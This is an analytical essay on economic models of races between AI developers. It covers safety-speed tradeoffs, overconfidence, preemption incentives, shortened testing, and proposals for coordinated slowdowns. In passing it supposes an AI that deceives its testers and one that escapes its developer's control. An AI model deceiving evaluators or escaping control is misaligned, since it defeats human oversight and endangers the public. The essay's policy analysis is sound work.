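Building unneeded data centers can lose investors their money, but releasing dangerous AI too early could harm people who had no part in the decision. In several economic models, rivalry alone can make developers hurry more than they would like. Overconfidence can make this worse, depending on what developers are overconfident about. Those who overrate their technical ability may take more care because they expect to win without skimping on safety, while those who overrate the safety of their AI take less care.

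### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the risk of catastrophe if it does. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

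One reason is that a firm's caution helps only if that firm wins. A careful firm makes the outcome safer about half the time against one equal rival, but only a tenth of the time against nine.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though winning has negative expected value. Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $400 billion, including those that stayed out. With two firms racing and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the winner gains $50 billion on average. With five firms racing and a 25% risk, the winner loses $25 billion on average. The expected value of winning turns negative once the risk passes 20%.

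If one of the five firms dropped out and the risk fell to 24%, that firm would lose $96 billion on average. It would lose less by staying in, $85 billion on average, because it would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. All five would be better off if nobody raced, even though none of them has misjudged anything.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above it, they make the outcome more dangerous. An oversupply of cheap compute could therefore make a race between two developers safer and a race between ten more dangerous. The model doesn't show where the critical number lies for frontier AI.

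### What developers know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked whether a race becomes safer when the competitors know more. In their model, each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

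The teams' choices also depend on their enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If n teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e.

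The table applies these formulas to teams with maximum enmity and a μ of 2.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information about a rival's progress is dangerous here because two teams that discover they are nearly level will both cut corners to get ahead. Halving enmity from its maximum reduces the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

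The result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) allow luck to affect who wins. Public information is then often safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Frontier AI probably involves much luck, so the case for keeping developers ignorant of each other is weak.

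In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is optimistic about its own capability is more careful. If two teams each know only their own capability, and both overrate it by a quarter without realizing that the other does too, the risk falls from 33% to 21% by the model's formulas. Similarly, two overconfident firms in a Tullock contest spend less than two realistic ones.

### Waiting to learn and the fear of being beaten

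A developer can often make its AI safer by waiting. Suppose deploying it costs $10 billion, a safe AI is worth $30 billion, and a catastrophe would cost every developer $100 billion. The AI has a 75% chance of being safe today and an 87.5% chance after another year of research. A developer with no rivals should wait, because it would lose $12.5 billion on average by deploying now and gain $3.75 billion on average by deploying in a year.

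If a rival is about to deploy an equally risky AI, a developer no longer benefits from waiting. It would earn nothing and still face a 25% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of $25 billion, twice the average loss from deploying first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice to deploy first. If an AI worth V costs I to deploy, is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each developer D, the first developer expects a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I and the second expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same for both, so going first is better whenever V is more than I/π, which is $13.3 billion in the example.

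Going first makes money on average only if the AI is worth more than $46.7 billion. Tan calls the range between the lower threshold and this one the "suicide region". If the catastrophe would cost $200 billion instead of $100 billion, the upper threshold rises to $80 billion but the lower one stays the same, so the greater danger makes deployment a worse bet without reducing the incentive to deploy.

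But the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the developer's choice only because the developer assumes its rival will deploy. If the rival would also wait, the developer is choosing between deploying and having both firms wait, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and speed up or pause in response. When the risk is low, they can only race. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. This result is more hopeful than Tan's, but it requires firms to see their rivals' progress. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release.

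Competition can also make firms deploy too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can launch their AI now or test it privately and launch later. A launch reveals whether that firm's AI is safe and, because the firms use similar technology, gives the rival evidence about the safety of its own. Each would like the other to take the risk, so they may launch later than would be best for their combined profits. This happens when private testing isn't very informative.

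Firms can err by launching too early or by waiting for each other, depending on how likely the AI is to be unsafe. When this probability is fairly low, they tend to launch too early because the first to launch gains a larger market share. As the probability rises, they start waiting for each other, and eventually neither would launch early even if they coordinated. Sometimes launching early and waiting are both stable outcomes, and each firm launches early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

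They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI and prevent further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. It is less reasonable for an AI that has escaped its developer's control, and rivals can learn from such a mistake only if they survive it.

### Overrating one's own safety

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to hurry. In the earlier example, suppose it believes that its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%. It would then expect going first to reduce the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth $5 billion. It would go first if the AI is worth more than $6.25 billion, instead of $13.3 billion.

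Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $200 billion, the premium is $10 billion, which covers the entire cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if its AI earned nothing. Developers who worry most about AI could therefore be the most eager to build it, and if both developers believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong.

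Developers could race quickly because they are rivals or because they underestimate the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When they race, the move takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and carries a 4% risk.

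Gan attributes most of the difference in risk to competition for the prize. But he took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated how intense the competition must be for well-informed developers to go that fast. In his model, developers who believed the risk was only about 12% would go just as fast with no prize for arriving first. The speed of a race therefore can't show whether competition or optimism about the risk explains it.

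### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

Development can move too fast even if developers are right about safety on average. Suppose a new kind of AI needs 12 months of testing. Five developers estimate the time independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. If each releases its AI after the testing time it estimated, the first release comes after about 8.5 months on average. With ten developers, it comes after about 7.4 months. If they all waited for the middle estimate, they would release after 12 months on average.

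Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if any member of a group can act alone, the group will act more often than it should, because only one member has to overestimate the benefits. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, can arise even among people who care only about the common good. Rivalry makes it worse if the other developers shorten their testing once the first has released its AI.

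Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the position of a developer that is ready before everyone else to the winner's curse at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less, and an experienced bidder allows for this by bidding less. The developer could similarly ask what the others know. It may just have tested faster, but it should consider that it may have missed something.

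Waiting for others to agree also has drawbacks, since a lone actor may be the only one who is right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of deferring to the group. The argument for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

### How fast developers release and how long they test

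OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and another 29 to reach GPT-5, in August 2025. GPT-5.1 followed three months later and GPT-5.2 a month after that. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Sam Altman reportedly responded by declaring a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. This suggests that rivalry sped up releases, but version numbers are a poor measure of progress, and several small updates may need no more testing than one large one.

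There is some evidence that testing has become shorter. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, so shorter tests aren't necessarily less thorough.

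*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats such reports as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. It also argues that competition should encourage firms to prevent many ordinary accidents, because customers want reliable products. A developer could therefore spend heavily on preventing coding errors by its AI but little on preventing rare disasters.

In a few cases, developers or journalists have linked a change in safety policy directly to rivals:

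- Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude in 2023, after ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.
- In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI and to speed up its reviews, following the success of ChatGPT.
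- In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax some of its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk AI without comparable safeguards.
- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models without adequate safety measures in place. A senior executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

These cases show that developers consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be, but not that the decisions made anyone less safe. Anthropic's 2023 release, for instance, may have added little risk once similar models were public.

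Departures by safety researchers are weaker evidence. Tan cites OpenAI, which disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The team worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He knew the company well, but he was on one side of an internal dispute over resources.

Journalists are also more likely to hear about a rushed launch than a careful delay. OpenAI postponed a freely downloadable model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, saying it could not take the model back once people had it. Nobody has published a full list of frontier releases that compares each developer's planned testing time with its actual testing time.

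In most of these cases, companies or journalists gave competition as the explanation. That is some evidence that the cause was rivalry rather than overconfidence, but companies would much prefer to blame competitors than admit they overrated their own safety.

### The case for speed

Delay would make people wait longer for the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

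Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to 10 million more deaths, but it would still save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Delay is therefore easily justified for people who think the risk is large and that time reduces it, but not for those who think the risk is tiny or that another year wouldn't reduce it.

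Another argument for speed is that researchers may need capable models to learn how to make such models safe. A team can't study how an AI deceives its testers until one can. If so, an extra year of testing is worth more once a powerful model exists than several years earlier. Gan's main calculation leaves this out, because he assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability.

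Slowing down can increase risk if a dangerous model is already in use, because the model creates risk every month until a safer one replaces it. In Gan's main example, delay still reduces risk because safety research progresses quickly enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

Supporters of speed also argue that a less careful country would win if careful developers slowed down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. A developer that races may therefore create some of the danger it hopes to avoid.

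### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that it had more than 1,300 signatures by late September. Amodei called for slower progress that month, writing that safety work needed time to keep up.

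On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. He predicts the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI even sooner. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this wait, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who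 Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

Critics doubt both the proposed slowdown and Amodei, who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone could make it harder for rivals to catch up, which is a good reason for the government to write the rule but not for thinking that slowing down is wrong.

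Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in Scientific American, says the big AI companies are joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

The plan also faces political obstacles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president favors light regulation and could veto any bill, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes.

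Even a binding limit may slow development less than it seems to. In Gan's model, halving the share of a developer's computing capacity devoted to research lengthens development only from 18 months to 22, because the developer's total capacity keeps growing. The data centers under construction would therefore reduce the effect of a rule that limits only the share of compute used for research.

### What would work against rivalry and what against overconfidence

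If developers already know the danger and are racing only because their rivals are, warning them won't slow them down. They need a rule that binds everyone, and they should welcome one.

One developer's restraint would achieve much less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution, but Gan finds that they slow only part of the way. Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore more useful for testing whether such a rule is practical than for slowing the industry.

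Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure to go first. In the example with a $30 billion AI, a developer would have no reason to hurry if the runner-up received about 28% of the value.

If developers are racing because they overestimate how safe their AI is, outside tests could slow them down even if no rule limited the pace of development. A developer that learns its AI is five times as dangerous as it thought may decide to wait. The audits in the White House Accord could therefore reduce overconfidence while doing little about rivalry. They would have to be independent, because a developer's own risk assessment would probably contain the same mistake.

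Making developers pay for the harm they cause works better against rivalry than against overconfidence. In the same example, going first is worth $12.5 billion more than going second. A $50 billion penalty for causing a catastrophe would cancel that advantage if the developer knew the risk was 25%. But if it thought the risk was 5%, it would expect to pay only $2.5 billion and would go ahead. Tan argues that even the threat of such a penalty deters reckless deployment, but a developer has little reason to fear the penalty if the catastrophe would bankrupt it anyway.

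Overconfidence about winning makes an agreement harder to reach. Suppose two developers could share a $100 billion prize equally, and racing would cost each of them $30 billion through a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of winning values the race at $20 billion and accepts the $50 billion share. One that thinks its chance is 85% values the race at $55 billion and refuses. If both think so, they will race even though each would be better off on average by sharing.

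A compulsory minimum testing period would help whether developers were rushing because of rivalry or optimism. It would also counter the unilateralist's curse by stopping the most optimistic developer from going first. But overconfident developers would be more likely to oppose it, since they would see only the delay. Evaluators inside companies could also help in both cases, by checking that rivals were keeping an agreement and by replacing a developer's judgment of its own safety with someone else's.

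At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Their answers fit rational rivalry better than overconfidence about safety, but they are weak evidence because they didn't commit either man to pausing.

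Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh show that trust can matter as much as enforcement. Two firms can end up racing until disaster strikes, even if both would prefer to stop, when each thinks the other may be a reckless competitor that will never stop and news of a rival's decision to stop is delayed. A developer that overrates its own caution compared with its rivals' is likely to distrust them too much, because it will expect them to break an agreement that it would keep.
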